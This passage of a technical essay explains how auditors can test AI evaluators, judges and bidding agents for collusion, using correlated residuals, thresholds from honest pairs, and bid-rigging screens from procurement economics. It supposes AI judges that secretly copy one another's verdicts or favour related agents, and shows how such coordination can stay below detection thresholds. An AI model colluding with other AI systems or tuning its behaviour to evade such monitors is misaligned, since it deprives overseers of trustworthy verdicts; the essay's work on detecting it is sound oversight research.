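All these tests assume that Z contains the circumstances that matter. In the earlier example, two honest evaluators each passed 90% of easy items and 10% of hard ones, and their correlation disappeared within each difficulty level. Now suppose difficulty really has four equally common levels, but the log still records only "easy" or "hard".

| Recorded as | Actual difficulty | Each evaluator passes | Both pass |
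|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Very easy | 100% | 100% |
| Easy | Fairly easy | 80% | 64% |
| Hard | Fairly hard | 20% | 4% |
| Hard | Very hard | 0% | 0% |

Each evaluator still passes 90% of the items recorded as easy. 82% of these items pass both evaluators, slightly more than the 81% expected under independence. The correlation within the "easy" label is (0.82 − 0.81) / 0.09, or 0.11, and it is the same within "hard". These evaluators have never communicated, yet their verdicts are slightly more correlated than those of the earlier pair, in which one evaluator secretly copied a tenth of the other's verdicts.

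The GCM flags them too. The average product of their residuals is 0.01 and its standard deviation is 0.12, so T is typically about √n / 12. With 1,000 items, the auditor will wrongly suspect them about four times in five, and with 4,000 items almost every time. The calculation is correct, since the verdicts are dependent given the label, but the auditor has mistakenly treated the label as if it were the difficulty.

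*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) shows the same effect in simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. Hot weather raises both, and controlling for the recorded temperature removes the link between them. Westfall and Yarkoni then replaced the recorded temperature with people's ratings of how hot it felt. Only 40% of the variation in these ratings reflected the actual temperature. With 120 days of data, ice cream sales still appeared to predict deaths in 92% of 10,000 simulations.

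Statistical corrections for coarse records need their own assumptions. *A Sample-Efficient Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2025) treats each recorded category as a range of values of a hidden continuous variable. It estimates how the hidden variables are related from how often each combination of categories occurs. This works if the hidden variables follow a joint normal distribution, which an auditor can't confirm from the categories alone.

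### What the auditor must declare in advance

Since every useful test depends on assumptions, an auditor who chooses them after seeing the verdicts can often get either answer. Wide bins may produce an alarm where narrow ones don't. The auditor should therefore name the test, the circumstances it will adjust for, and the bins or regression method before checking how the verdicts line up. Chen and colleagues' method includes a version of this rule, because the auditor can use the circumstances, but not the decisions, to choose the bins.

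The auditor should also explain in the declaration why the assumptions are reasonable for these agents. For example, someone who knows the evaluators can dispute the claim that ten extra words rarely change a verdict. For a regression, the auditor can state how accurate the predictions need to be for the planned number of cases, and drop the test if predictions on held-out cases are less accurate than that.

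It should also say how much unrecorded variation would explain away an alarm. If two honest evaluators respond to hidden difficulty in the same way, the correlation it creates within a label is

r = s² / [p(1 − p)],

where p is their pass rate for that label and s is the standard deviation of the true pass rates of the items in it. Suppose the auditor finds a correlation of 0.3 where both evaluators pass half the items. Hidden difficulty could explain this only if s is about 27 percentage points, for example if half the items have a 77% chance of passing and the other half 23%. People who know the tasks can judge whether items with the same label differ that much.

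Finally, the auditor has to specify how much dependence to expect from honest evaluators, which may not be zero for related agents. According to *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026), AI judges that share a base model, a prompt template or a history of preference tuning plausibly make related errors even after adjustment for a common factor.

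## Shared causes, and how much dependence is normal without collusion

An auditor who finds unexplained dependence can log more about each task, such as its topic, its author or the time of day, and each addition may explain some of the remaining dependence. But the auditor can never prove the log is complete, because an unrecorded common cause can reproduce any pattern of verdicts.

### A hidden cause can fit any log

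In the example of easy and hard items, the two honest evaluators both pass 41% of items, both fail 41%, and each is the only one to pass another 9%. Exactly the same log would result if every item carried a hidden tag that determined both verdicts. Both evaluators would pass items tagged A (41% of items), only the first would pass those tagged B (9%), only the second would pass those tagged C (9%), and both would fail those tagged D (41%). Because the tag determines both verdicts, the evaluators are conditionally independent given the tag.

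Suppes and Zanotti (1981), in *When Are Probabilistic Explanations Possible?*, proved that this trick works for any number of yes-or-no decisions that have a joint distribution, meaning a consistent set of probabilities for every combination of decisions. If all the evaluators in a log judge the same items, their decisions always have a joint distribution, because the auditor can count how often each combination occurs. Suppes, de Barros and Oas (1996), in *A Collection of Probabilistic Hidden-Variable Theorems and Counterexamples*, gave a version that also covers scores and bids.

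The tags are obviously contrived, which Suppes and Zanotti say severely limits their scientific interest. *Causation, Measurement Relevance and No-conspiracy in EPR* (2009) points out that theorems of this kind show only that nobody can rule out a common cause, not that one exists.

However, less contrived causes often fit just as well. Hofer-Szabó, Rédei and Szabó showed in *On Reichenbach's common cause principle and Reichenbach's notion of common cause* that for any two positively correlated events, a range of yes-or-no common causes is possible, some strong and some weak. The first two rows below use their equations on the same log, and the third is an explanation with a hidden channel.

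| Explanation | What the evaluators do | Share that both pass |
|---|---|---|
| Half the items are easy | Each passes 90% of easy items and 10% of the rest | 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 41% |
| 39% of the items are trivial | Each passes every trivial item and 18% of the rest | 0.39 + 0.61 × 0.03 = 41% |
| The second evaluator copies | It copies the first on 64% of items and tosses a coin on the rest | 0.5 × (0.64 + 0.36 × 0.5) = 41% |

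Each evaluator passes half the items in all three cases. With a longer log, we could estimate the 41% more precisely, but we still couldn't tell which of the three cases produced it.

An assumption about how a hidden cause works can make it testable. Suppose two evaluators are interchangeable and hidden difficulty affects them equally, so that they have the same chance of passing any item. According to Suppes and colleagues, such a hidden cause exists if and only if the correlation between the verdicts is zero or positive. Difficulty that affects both evaluators equally moves their verdicts in the same direction, so a negative correlation needs another explanation. It might be turn-taking, a feature that one evaluator likes and the other dislikes, or an artefact of subtracting each item's average score during the audit.

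### Influence or similarity

Social scientists have the same difficulty with groups of people who behave alike. Manski (1991) called it the reflection problem in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, and he explained the name in a later lecture, *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006). If you saw a person and their mirror image move at almost the same time and knew nothing about optics, you couldn't tell, however long you watched, whether the person moves the image, the image moves the person, or something else moves both.

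A simplified version of Manski's model shows what goes wrong. Suppose each AI evaluator's score is

y = βm + z,

where m is the average score given by evaluators in its family, z is the evaluator's own leniency in points, and β is how strongly it follows its family. If everyone in a family is equally lenient, they all give the same score, so m equals y and the equation becomes

y = z / (1 − β).

Suppose one family scores work 10 points higher than it deserves. Its members could produce the same scores by each being 10 points too lenient and ignoring one another (β = 0), or by each being only 5 points too lenient and following one another (β = 0.5), since 5 / 0.5 is also 10.

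The auditor can do better if leniency varies within families and the log records it. An evaluator that is one point more lenient than the rest of its family scores one point higher, but a family that is one point more lenient on average scores 1 / (1 − β) points higher, which is two points if β is 0.5. The auditor can work out β by comparing these two effects, but must assume that families don't differ in any unrecorded way that affects their scores, which rules out the hidden common cause that the auditor was worried about.

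The auditor must also know in advance which agents might follow which. Manski proved that a researcher who doesn't know how people form their reference groups can't work it out from their behaviour. He thinks this is why economists and sociologists have kept disagreeing about how much people influence one another, since the available data fit both views.

Influence has to come before its effect, but Shalizi and Thomas (2010) showed in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* that timestamps are not enough to establish influence. In their example, Ian jumps off a bridge after his friend Joey does. Joey may have inspired him, but they might also be friends because both love thrills, or the bridge might be collapsing.

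Suppose two friends, Joey and Ian, are both thrill-seekers, and nobody has recorded this. If Joey jumps off a bridge, that is evidence that he likes thrills. Because friends tend to be alike, it is also evidence that Ian likes them, which affects what Ian does next. So Joey's past behaviour predicts Ian's future behaviour even if Ian never noticed the jump. Shalizi and Thomas proved that nobody can separate this effect of shared traits from influence using observational data alone, unless they make strong assumptions or measure the relevant traits.

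Some researchers had proposed a test based on one-sided friendships. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, then Joey should influence Ian more than the reverse, whereas shared tastes should link them equally in both directions. Shalizi and Thomas ran 5,000 simulations of 400 people who chose friends partly by similarity and never influenced one another. The difference between the two directions should have been positive in about half the runs, but it was positive in about 77%. The test failed because people tended to name friends with more typical traits, so the namers and the named differed systematically.

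*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) separates two things that can be mistaken for contagion between friends, their initial similarity and their shared environment. Related AI evaluators often have both. Two evaluators built on the same model share its training, and their operators may also have copied the same recommended prompt.

Shalizi and Thomas mention an approach by Elwert and Christakis that an auditor could borrow. Elwert and Christakis look for a third person who is as similar to Ian as Joey is, but who can't have influenced him. If Ian's behaviour follows Joey's more closely than it follows the third person's, the excess is presumably due to influence. An auditor could compare two suspicious deployments of a model with deployments of the same model at companies that have no contact with either. The auditor would then need to know how closely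 the behaviour of unconnected deployments is normally correlated.

### Bidding agents built on the same model

Xu and colleagues measured this by having AI models bid for artificial orders in an auction where the highest bid wins. They gave each of 20 models from 19 developers three different prompts, which made 60 agents. Every agent bid in 200 rounds at each of five temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next word, and at zero the model nearly always chooses the most likely one.

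Each order had six recorded features: its size, volatility, urgency and complexity, the number of competing bidders, and the quoted spread between buying and selling prices. Xu and colleagues correlated the residuals of each pair of agents, as Bajari and Ye did with road contractors, for three imaginary auditors:

- The weakest auditor fits a straight-line regression on size and volatility only.
- The middle auditor fits a straight-line regression on all six features.
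- The strictest auditor also includes squares and interactions of the features, and predicts each bid with a regression fitted to other rounds, so that overfitting can't create a correlation.

| Temperature | Same model, weakest auditor | Same model, middle auditor | Same model, strictest auditor | Different models, strictest auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.147 | 0.084 | 0.070 | 0.006 |
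| 0.3 | 0.110 | 0.059 | 0.053 | 0.0001 |
| 0.6 | 0.066 | 0.033 | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| 1.0 | 0.028 | 0.007 | −0.008 | 0.001 |
| 1.4 | 0.028 | 0.006 | −0.004 | −0.001 |

At temperature 0.3, about half of the correlation that the weakest auditor finds between deployments of the same model comes from features it ignores. This auditor also finds a correlation of 0.023 between different models, which disappears once the auditor accounts for everything the agents saw. Deployments of the same model still have a correlation of 0.053 after this adjustment (95% confidence interval 0.030 to 0.078), even though the agents had different prompts and no agreement with each other. This correlation ranged from −0.05 to 0.17 across developers.

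The correlation shrinks as the temperature rises, because random noise dilutes whatever the bids have in common. Xu and colleagues tested this trend by shuffling the temperature labels within each developer's results and got a p-value of 0.002 for the strictest auditor. The evidence at individual temperatures is weaker, since that auditor's confidence interval excludes zero only at temperature 0.3. The estimate is higher at temperature 0, but its interval runs from −0.025 to 0.154.

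Xu and colleagues suggest that regulators could require a higher temperature, but the spread of the bids rose from 10.1 at the lowest temperature to 18.1 at the highest. An AI judge run at a higher temperature would probably give less consistent verdicts.

A correlation of 0.053 is also very small. A test on a single pair would detect it about 11% of the time with 200 rounds, and 80% of the time with around 2,800. The experiment could find it only by averaging over 60 pairs. Many of the models were small or old even when the paper appeared, including Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, so the figure is a poor guide to current models.

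### AI judges that make the same mistakes

AI judges, even those from different developers, can be far more closely related than these bidders. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 human annotators.

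The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. To show what this does to a panel, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics for the effective number of independent votes:

n_eff = k / [1 + (k − 1) × r].

The effective number of independent judges is k / (1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of judges and r is their average correlation. For this panel, that is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas nine independent judges with the same error rates would all be wrong on fewer than one.

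Difficulty is the obvious common cause, so Kohli divided the items into three groups by how much the human annotators disagreed, then shuffled each judge's errors within each group. The average correlation in the shuffled data was 0.060, so this measure of difficulty explains only a little of the observed 0.391. However, it measures what people find difficult. The models also made systematic errors of their own, such as labeling items as contradictions when people didn't, and these accounted for about half of the wrong answers on the items that every judge got wrong.

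Errors were only slightly more correlated within a family (about 0.44) than across families (0.39), and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, 0.60. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.5 had no effect, unlike in the bidding experiment, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

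Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two answers was better. On 400 items with known preferences, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors correlated at 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

The answer key is another common cause and could account for part of this. If the key is wrong on an item, every judge that answers correctly is marked wrong together. Suppose the key is wrong on 4% of items, and each judge independently makes real mistakes on 4%. The judges will then appear about 92% accurate, and their recorded errors will have a correlation of 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly flipping up to 10% of the labels raised the average correlation in a panel of ten weaker judges only from 0.208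 to 0.226. But those judges were wrong more than a third of the time, so a few bad labels mattered much less.

Hossain and colleagues also found that a judge's ability mattered more than its provider in how closely its errors correlated with those of other judges. Leading models' errors correlated at 0.40 with those of other models from the same provider and 0.42 with those from other providers, but at only 0.07 with those of smaller open models. Adjusting for how difficult each item was for the open models left the correlation between leading models almost unchanged on this dataset, and the experiment doesn't identify what causes it.

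An auditor looking for ties between related judges must therefore compare a suspected pair with other pairs of similar ability. Suppose two leading models from one provider have a correlation of 0.40, while pairs made up of one leading model and one small model average 0.07. This gap does not establish a special relationship, because two leading models from rival providers would show it as well.

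Correlated errors can be hard to interpret even between two versions of one model. When Hossain and colleagues trained a Qwen model twice as a judge, changing only the random seed, the two versions' errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 for different models. A shared preference for predictable text is another possible cause. Awuni and colleagues found that judges' preference for their own model family shrank by 61% after adjusting for how predictable the text was to each judge.

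Correlated errors also affect how much evidence a log contains. If ten judges vote on 100 items, the log has 1,000 votes but only 100 independent items. Hossain and colleagues drew thousands of such samples to compare two sets of answers. A test that treated every vote as independent found a significant difference in 79% of the samples, while one that treated each item as a single observation found one in 52%. An auditor who treats votes as independent will overstate the evidence in the same way.

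*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an even higher correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Spiro concludes that the three are in effect "a single oracle with noise".

This number is misleading because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. On each question, the same outcome is subtracted from every model's forecast, and this alone makes the errors move together. Two forecasters who ignore the questions and independently pick random numbers between 0 and 1 would also have correlated errors. If half the events happen, the variance of each error is 1/12 from the random number plus 1/4 from the outcome, which is 1/3. The errors share only the outcome's 1/4, so their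 correlation is (1/4) / (1/3), or 0.75, which is almost the same as the AI models' result.

An auditor can avoid the problem by calculating the correlation separately for events that happened and events that didn't. Spiro contrasts 0.77 with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but the comparison is fair only if the human studies defined errors the same way.

The three models share a clear bias, as all of them overestimated how often the answer would be yes. But Xu and colleagues read too much into the difference between the 0.77 correlation and the near-zero correlation they found between different bidding models. They suggest that forecasters agree because they all approach the same truth, while bidding has no right answer. That may be true, but subtracting the same outcome from every forecast could account for much of the difference.

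### Setting a threshold from honest pairs

An auditor who tests judges against a correlation of zero can flag judges who are honest but related. With 1,000 items, a test against zero with a 5% false-positive rate flags any correlation above about 0.06. The lowest of the 36 correlations in Kohli's panel was 0.16, so the test would flag every pair, although nothing suggests that any of these judges colluded.

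An auditor can set a better threshold by calculating the correlation for each of many pairs that had no opportunity to coordinate, then choosing the value that only 5% of those correlations exceed. The correlations in Kohli's panel had a mean of 0.391 and a standard deviation of 0.111. If they roughly follow a normal distribution, the threshold is 0.391 + 1.645 × 0.111, or about 0.57. Two of the 36 pairs exceed it, and in both, the two members come from different developers.

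This threshold misses a lot of coordination. Suppose two judges have equal error rates and an average correlation of 0.39, and one starts secretly copying the other's answers on a random tenth of the items. Their correlation rises to 0.9 × 0.39 + 0.1, or 0.45, which is well within the honest range. The copying judge would have to copy about 30% of the answers before the pair reached the threshold. More items wouldn't help much, because the differences between honest pairs are real, and more data would only measure them more precisely.

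Xu and colleagues found a more severe form of the same problem in a real market. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger that grows one block of transactions at a time. Firms called builders assemble possible blocks and bid to have theirs chosen. Intermediaries publish the bids, so this is one of the few markets where anyone can see who bid what. The data cover 24 days, 77,684 bids and 39 builders.

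Xu and colleagues removed the effects of public information, then calculated the correlation between each pair of builders' residuals. Among pairs that met in at least 1,000 auctions, 5% had a correlation above 0.91. Some of these pairs are one company bidding under several names, which is legal. Excluding pairs that public labels assign to the same operator lowers the top-5% cutoff to 0.81. Also excluding pairs that submit bids at almost the same moment lowers it to 0.50.

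The range is wide because the timing filter relies on a guess that builders who submit together share equipment or an operator. If some of them are real competitors, 0.50 is too low. It could also be too high, because nobody has established that the remaining pairs, which Xu and colleagues call "lawful-or-unattributed", are honest. If some of these builders do collude, they raise the threshold and make their own collusion harder to detect.

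Collecting more data does not lower the threshold. To check this, Xu and colleagues took 55 pairs that had met in at least 3,000 auctions and recalculated their correlations using smaller random samples of those auctions.

| Auctions used per pair | Correlation exceeded by 5% of pairs | The same figure after shuffling the bids |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.910 | 0.153 |
| 300 | 0.902 | 0.085 |
| 1,000 | 0.898 | 0.050 |
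| 3,000 | 0.893 | 0.028 |

The right-hand column shows how much correlation chance alone produces, which shrinks quickly as the sample grows. The middle column hardly changes, so chance does not explain the correlation between these builders. The correlation probably has an ordinary cause, since builders can see many of the same pending transactions and react to the same opportunities.

Xu and colleagues say that the threshold is 20 to 32 times what sampling error alone would require. That comparison assumes 20,000 shared auctions, far more than the 5,408 in the data. Shuffling the actual bids gave them a sampling threshold of 0.088, which makes the ratio roughly 6 to 9, still large enough to make a test against zero useless.

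They also tried to adjust for unrecorded common causes by estimating five hidden factors from the bids and removing them. These factors accounted for 86% of the variation, but the threshold fell only to 0.825, and the correlation expected from chance rose from 0.114 to 0.233. The adjustment is also risky for an auditor, because factors estimated from the agents' own decisions can contain the coordination the auditor is looking for.

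Coordination below the threshold can be expensive. Xu and colleagues estimate that five builders whose bids were correlated at 0.50 could cost sellers 4.6% of their revenue, and that two builders could cost them about 0.5%.

### Counting independent decision-makers

Xu and colleagues conclude that auditors of such markets should stop trying to separate conspiracies from companies that legally bid under several names. In five pairs of builders, the two builders' bids had correlations of up to 0.992 and they almost never outbid each other, as cartel partners would, but each pair belonged to a single operator. A screen for collusion would flag these legal arrangements first.

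One proposal is to ask how many independent decision-makers the market contains. Correlated bids are good evidence that two builders share an operator. If you pick one pair of builders that share an operator and one pair that don't, the first pair's bids are more correlated about 95% of the time. But the known examples come from only six operators, so the confidence interval is wide, from 75% to 99%.

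How concentrated the market appears depends heavily on the count. The Herfindahl index, a standard measure of concentration, is the sum of the competitors' squared shares, where a bidder's share is the fraction of the time it has the top bid. One divided by the index gives the number of equal-sized competitors that would produce the same concentration.

| How bidders are counted | Groups | Herfindahl index | Equivalent equal competitors |
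|---|---|---|---|
| Each name separately | 40 | 0.066 | 15 |
| Names with the same labelled operator together | 23 | 0.228 | 4.4 |
| Labels plus similar bidding behaviour | 20 | 0.278 | 3.6 |

These figures come from a single day because the labels are incomplete. The labels cover only 24 of the 48 builders active that day. They depend on blocks that a builder has won, so a builder that never wins gets none. The longer dataset includes few of the winning blocks, so only 9 of the 39 builders have labels there.

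Grouping bidders by behaviour alone is unreliable. At one setting, the method split one operator's five names across different groups and merged two separately labelled operators. The estimated increase in concentration ranged from 42% to 143%, depending on the settings.

The builders in this market don't use language models, so the auction data are not direct evidence about AI agents. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that only an argument connects their two studies. The experiment shows that a shared model can create dependence, and the market data show how much dependence an auditor may have to tolerate.

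A company with a panel of AI evaluators can count independent sources more easily in one respect, because it usually knows which model each evaluator runs on. Ten evaluators built on two models give at most two independent judgements on any blind spot that comes from the model. But counting models or developers can still give too high a number, as in Kohli's panel, which had seven model families and was worth about two independent votes. The effective number of votes is a better guide, although Hossain and colleagues warn that it summarises lost information and doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. Calculating it from errors also requires a set of items with trusted answers.

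A company can use a count to see when ten approvals provide much less evidence than ten independent opinions would. This matters whether the cause is collusion or a shared blind spot, though the auditor can't tell from the count whether anyone is cheating.

### When few pairs collude

Even with a good threshold, most flags will be wrong if collusion is rare, as rigged tenders are. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 pairs, about as many as 45 agents can form, and 1% of the pairs collude. The test flags 5% of honest pairs and 80% of colluding pairs.

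| | Pairs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Colluding | 10 | 8 |
| Honest | 990 | about 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | about 58 |

Only 8 of the 58 flags (14%) are correct. For half of the flags to be correct at the same power, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.8%. If the threshold is based on honest pairs, lowering the rate means raising the threshold, which also misses more colluding pairs.

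If the false alarms were due to chance, testing the flagged pairs again on new data would remove most of them. The second test would flag about 6 of the 8 colluding pairs and only 2 or 3 of the 50 honest ones, so roughly 70% of the remaining flags would be correct.

But an honest pair may also exceed the threshold because its agents share a model, a prompt or a blind spot. That cause will still be there next month, so the pair will fail again. In Kohli's panel, with 1,000 items, chance would move a correlation by only about 0.03, so most of the differences between pairs would persist. If all 50 false alarms have lasting causes, repeating the test removes almost none of them and loses one or two of the colluding pairs.

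## Bidding patterns that competition cannot explain

Shared models, prompts and blind spots can make honest agents' decisions correlated, but they don't explain why an agent would turn down an easy gain. Economists have built another group of cartel tests on this idea, which look for choices a firm would not make if it were only trying to win contracts at a profit, even if its costs and information closely resembled its rivals'.

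### Winners that could have charged more

Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Screens for Non-Competitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, studied sealed bids for public works in Japan. They had about 7,100 auctions from 14 municipalities and about 78,000 from the national government. The lowest bid wins if it is no higher than the reserve price, which is the most the buyer will pay. For every bid, they calculated

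Δ = (own bid − lowest rival bid) / reserve price.

Δ is negative for the winner and positive for everyone else. In the municipal auctions, half of the losing bids had a Δ below 0.02, but very few were nearly equal to the winning bid. A histogram of Δ has a visible gap at zero, so winners could often have bid slightly higher and still won.

Rounding doesn't explain the gap, which disappeared when Chassang and colleagues removed the lowest bid from each auction and repeated the calculation. The gap was also much smaller among bids below 80% of the reserve price, where collusion is less likely. Japan's Fair Trade Commission investigated four bidding rings in the national data, and in three of them the gap disappeared once the investigation began. The fourth ring, which supplied pre-stressed concrete, at first denied the charges and seems to have kept colluding for some time.

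As in Bajari and Ye's model, a firm with cost c that bids b expects a profit of (b − c) D(b), where D(b) is the firm's own belief about its chance of winning. If the firm is competing, a higher bid b′ can't be worth more to it:

(b − c) D(b) ≥ (b′ − c) D(b′).

Rearranging gives

b D(b) − b′ D(b′) ≥ c [D(b) − D(b′)].

The right-hand side can't be negative, because costs aren't negative and a higher bid never improves the chance of winning. So b′ D(b′) can't exceed b D(b), which is the same as

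[ln D(b′) − ln D(b)] / [ln b′ − ln b] ≤ −1.

The left-hand side is the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage change in the chance of winning when the bid rises by 1%. A competitive firm that raises its bid by 1% must therefore expect to lose at least about 1% of its wins.

Suppose an auditor has 10,000 bids, of which 2,000 won. The auditor raises each bid by 1% in turn, keeping the rivals' bids fixed, and counts how many would still have won. If the firms were competing, at least 20 of the 2,000 wins should disappear. If only 5 do, the chance of winning falls from 20% to 19.95%, an elasticity of about −0.25, and the firms would have earned more on average by bidding 1% higher. The auditor doesn't need to know the firms' costs, because a firm that wins less often also has less work to pay for.

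### How many bids must be non-competitive

The same figures give a minimum for the share of bids that are non-competitive. In the example, raising bids by 1% increases expected revenue by an average of 0.15% of the bid. A competitive bid can't gain from the increase, and any other bid can gain at most 1%, which happens if it is certain to win at either price. So at least 15% of the bids must be non-competitive, before allowing for sampling error.

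In their full method, Chassang and colleagues consider several changes to each bid at once. A computer searches the beliefs firms could have held about their chances of winning and finds the largest share of bids that could have been competitive, given the data.

Firms may know things that the auditor doesn't, such as that a rival's machine has broken down, so the auditor can't work out what a firm believed in any one auction. But the auditor only needs the firms' average belief. If firms see the results of past auctions and aren't systematically wrong, then over many auctions the share of bids that would have won at a higher price approaches the firms' average estimate of their chance of winning at that price. This holds even if their costs are related to one another and change with every auction.

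The auditor must select auctions using only information that the bidder had before bidding. For example, the auditor can select all auctions in a city, but not all auctions the bidder won, because the bidder's win rate in that sample is 100% even though it could not have been certain of winning beforehand.

In the city of Tsuchiura, where earlier research had found evidence of collusion, 22.6% of bids won. A bidder who raised a bid by 0.08% would have won almost as often. From this alone, Chassang and colleagues concluded with 95% confidence that at least 13% of the bids were non-competitive.

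Cutting a bid by 2% would have raised the average chance of winning from 22.6% to 66.2%. That cut would have more than doubled the expected profit of a firm that charged 10% more than its costs. A firm with a markup of only 2.5% would not have gained from it. But raising its bid by 0.08% would have increased that firm's profit on each contract it won by more than 3%, so it should have bid higher unless doing so would have lost it a similar share of its wins. A firm's costs can't be both high enough to explain why it didn't bid less and low enough to explain why it didn't bid more. If markups were at least 2.5%, at most 40% of the bids were competitive.

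This stronger result depends on the assumed markup, and one estimate for highway contracts in Michigan is as low as 0.1%. When Chassang and colleagues combined all the auctions in each dataset, they found very little with the test for higher bids, probably because competitive auctions diluted the pattern. But when they tested firms separately, they found that 18 of the 30 most active firms in the municipal data, and 24 of the 30 in the national data, had made at least some non-competitive bids.

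A firm can fail a test without colluding if it is wrong about how its rivals bid. Random mistakes are a less likely explanation, since they would tend to fill the gap. A cartel that raises all its bids by the same percentage can pass the test for higher bids, because everyone's chances of winning stay the same. The test for lower bids will detect the cartel only if the auditor knows enough about costs to tell that the margins are too large.

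An auditor can apply these tests directly to AI agents that bid for work, if the agents are trying to make a profit. A model that tends to bid round numbers might also miss easy gains, without any coordination. The tests apply to an AI evaluator only if it can gain from its verdicts and the log records what a different verdict would have earned.

Suppose a checker earns a point for every verdict that later proves correct. It passes 200 tasks by related agents even though it could see that each had failed an automated test, and 120 of them turn out to be faulty. Failing all 200 would have earned it 120 points instead of 80. The checker could have scored higher by using information it already had, so it either favoured the related agents or is bad at its job. This comparison works only if checkers are rewarded for correct verdicts.

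### Close contests

An auditor can also look at what happens when two bids are almost equal. Kawai and Nakabayashi (2014), in *Detecting Large-Scale Collusion in Procurement Auctions*, used the rebidding rule in Japan's national auctions. The reserve price is secret, and if every bid is above it, the buyer announces the lowest bid and asks the same firms to bid again, usually about 30 minutes later. This happened in about a fifth of the auctions.

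If the two lowest bids in the first round were almost the same, the runner-up should have about an even chance of bidding lower than the leader in the second. It may have an advantage, since it knows how narrowly it lost, while the leader doesn't know that anyone was close. Kawai and Nakabayashi looked at first-round gaps of less than 1% of the reserve price.

| First-round bidders compared | Auctions | Higher bidder matched or beat the lower one in round two |
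|---|---|---|
| Lowest and second-lowest | 2,160 | 56 (2.6%) |
| Second- and third-lowest | 5,218 | 2,555 (49.0%) |

The second row makes it hard to attribute the pattern to cost differences. If a 1% gap between bids could hide a real cost advantage, the second-lowest bidder should also have stayed ahead of the third. A cartel explains both rows, because it must protect its chosen winner but need not care who comes second. *Collusion in Public Procurement* (Chassang and Kawai, 2025) reports that the first-round leader stayed ahead more than 95% of the time, even when the two lowest bids were almost tied.

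The second-round margins are also suspicious. In hundreds of auctions, the first-round runner-up lost the second round by a tiny amount, but it almost never won by a tiny amount. If the firms hadn't known each other's bids, narrow wins should have been about as common as narrow losses. The final version of the study, *Detecting Large-Scale Collusion in Procurement Auctions* (2022), identified more than 1,000 firms whose behaviour was inconsistent with competition. These firms had won about 15,000 projects, or 37% of the total.

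Most auctions have only one round. For these, *Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues, 2022) compares firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost. Cartels often take turns winning or let the current supplier keep the contract, but honest markets can show the same patterns, because a busy firm has higher costs and bids less aggressively, and the current supplier already knows the job. These differences affect how often a firm wins overall, but when two competitive bids are almost identical, each firm should win about half the time, whether it is busy or idle, the current supplier or a newcomer.

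Kawai and colleagues first tried this on school milk contracts in Ohio, where dairies around Cincinnati had agreed not to undercut a school district's current supplier. The agreement is barely visible in overall win rates. Averaged over the years, current suppliers won 86% of the time when only cartel members bid (excluding two years when the cartel broke down) and 81% when no cartel member bid. The two groups differed much more in near-ties. Among cartel members, a narrow winner was 38 percentage points more likely than a narrow loser to be the current supplier, compared with a statistically insignificant 7 points among the other dairies. But the cartel sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 38-point difference runs from roughly 2 to 73.

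They then studied about 11,200 municipal auctions in Japan, in places where winning bids were not isolated. Firms that narrowly lost had recently won more work than firms that narrowly won, by 0.14 standard deviations, as would happen if firms took turns winning. The difference was 0.24 among high bids and close to zero among low ones, as expected if collusion raises prices. As a check, they compared firms that narrowly came second with firms that narrowly came third and found no significant difference.

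Among the low bids, narrow winners were still 32 percentage points more likely than narrow losers to be the current supplier. This result fits less well, and Kawai and colleagues suggest that some of the low bids may also be non-competitive.

Kawai, Nakabayashi and Shimamoto, in *A Study of Bid-Rigging in Procurement Auctions*, used the test in five countries and estimated that at least about 5% of Indonesia's electronic procurement auctions were non-competitive. However, firms can respond to the test. In a separate experiment, Kawai and Nakabayashi found signs that firms told about it hid the evidence and kept colluding.

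To use this test on an AI evaluator, an auditor needs numerical scores and many close contests. Suppose a judge scores two candidates per contest on a 100-point scale, and the related candidate wins 120 of the 200 contests decided by less than a point. If each candidate had an even chance, a result this lopsided would occur about 0.5% of the time.

However, the test would miss the simplest kind of favouritism. If the judge adds five points to everything a related agent produces, scores nearly tie when that agent's work is about five points worse, and the agent still wins only about half of these near-ties. The test does detect a judge that adjusts its scores to tip close contests, but that doesn't show coordination. One judge sets both scores and needs no partner, whereas each firm in an auction sets only its own bid.

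### Classifiers that learn from convicted cartels

The tests so far start from a theory of what competing firms would do. Authorities also use simpler screens based on how cartels have behaved. When firms agree on a winner and the others submit cover bids, the losing bids often cluster. A common screen is therefore the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the bids divided by their average.

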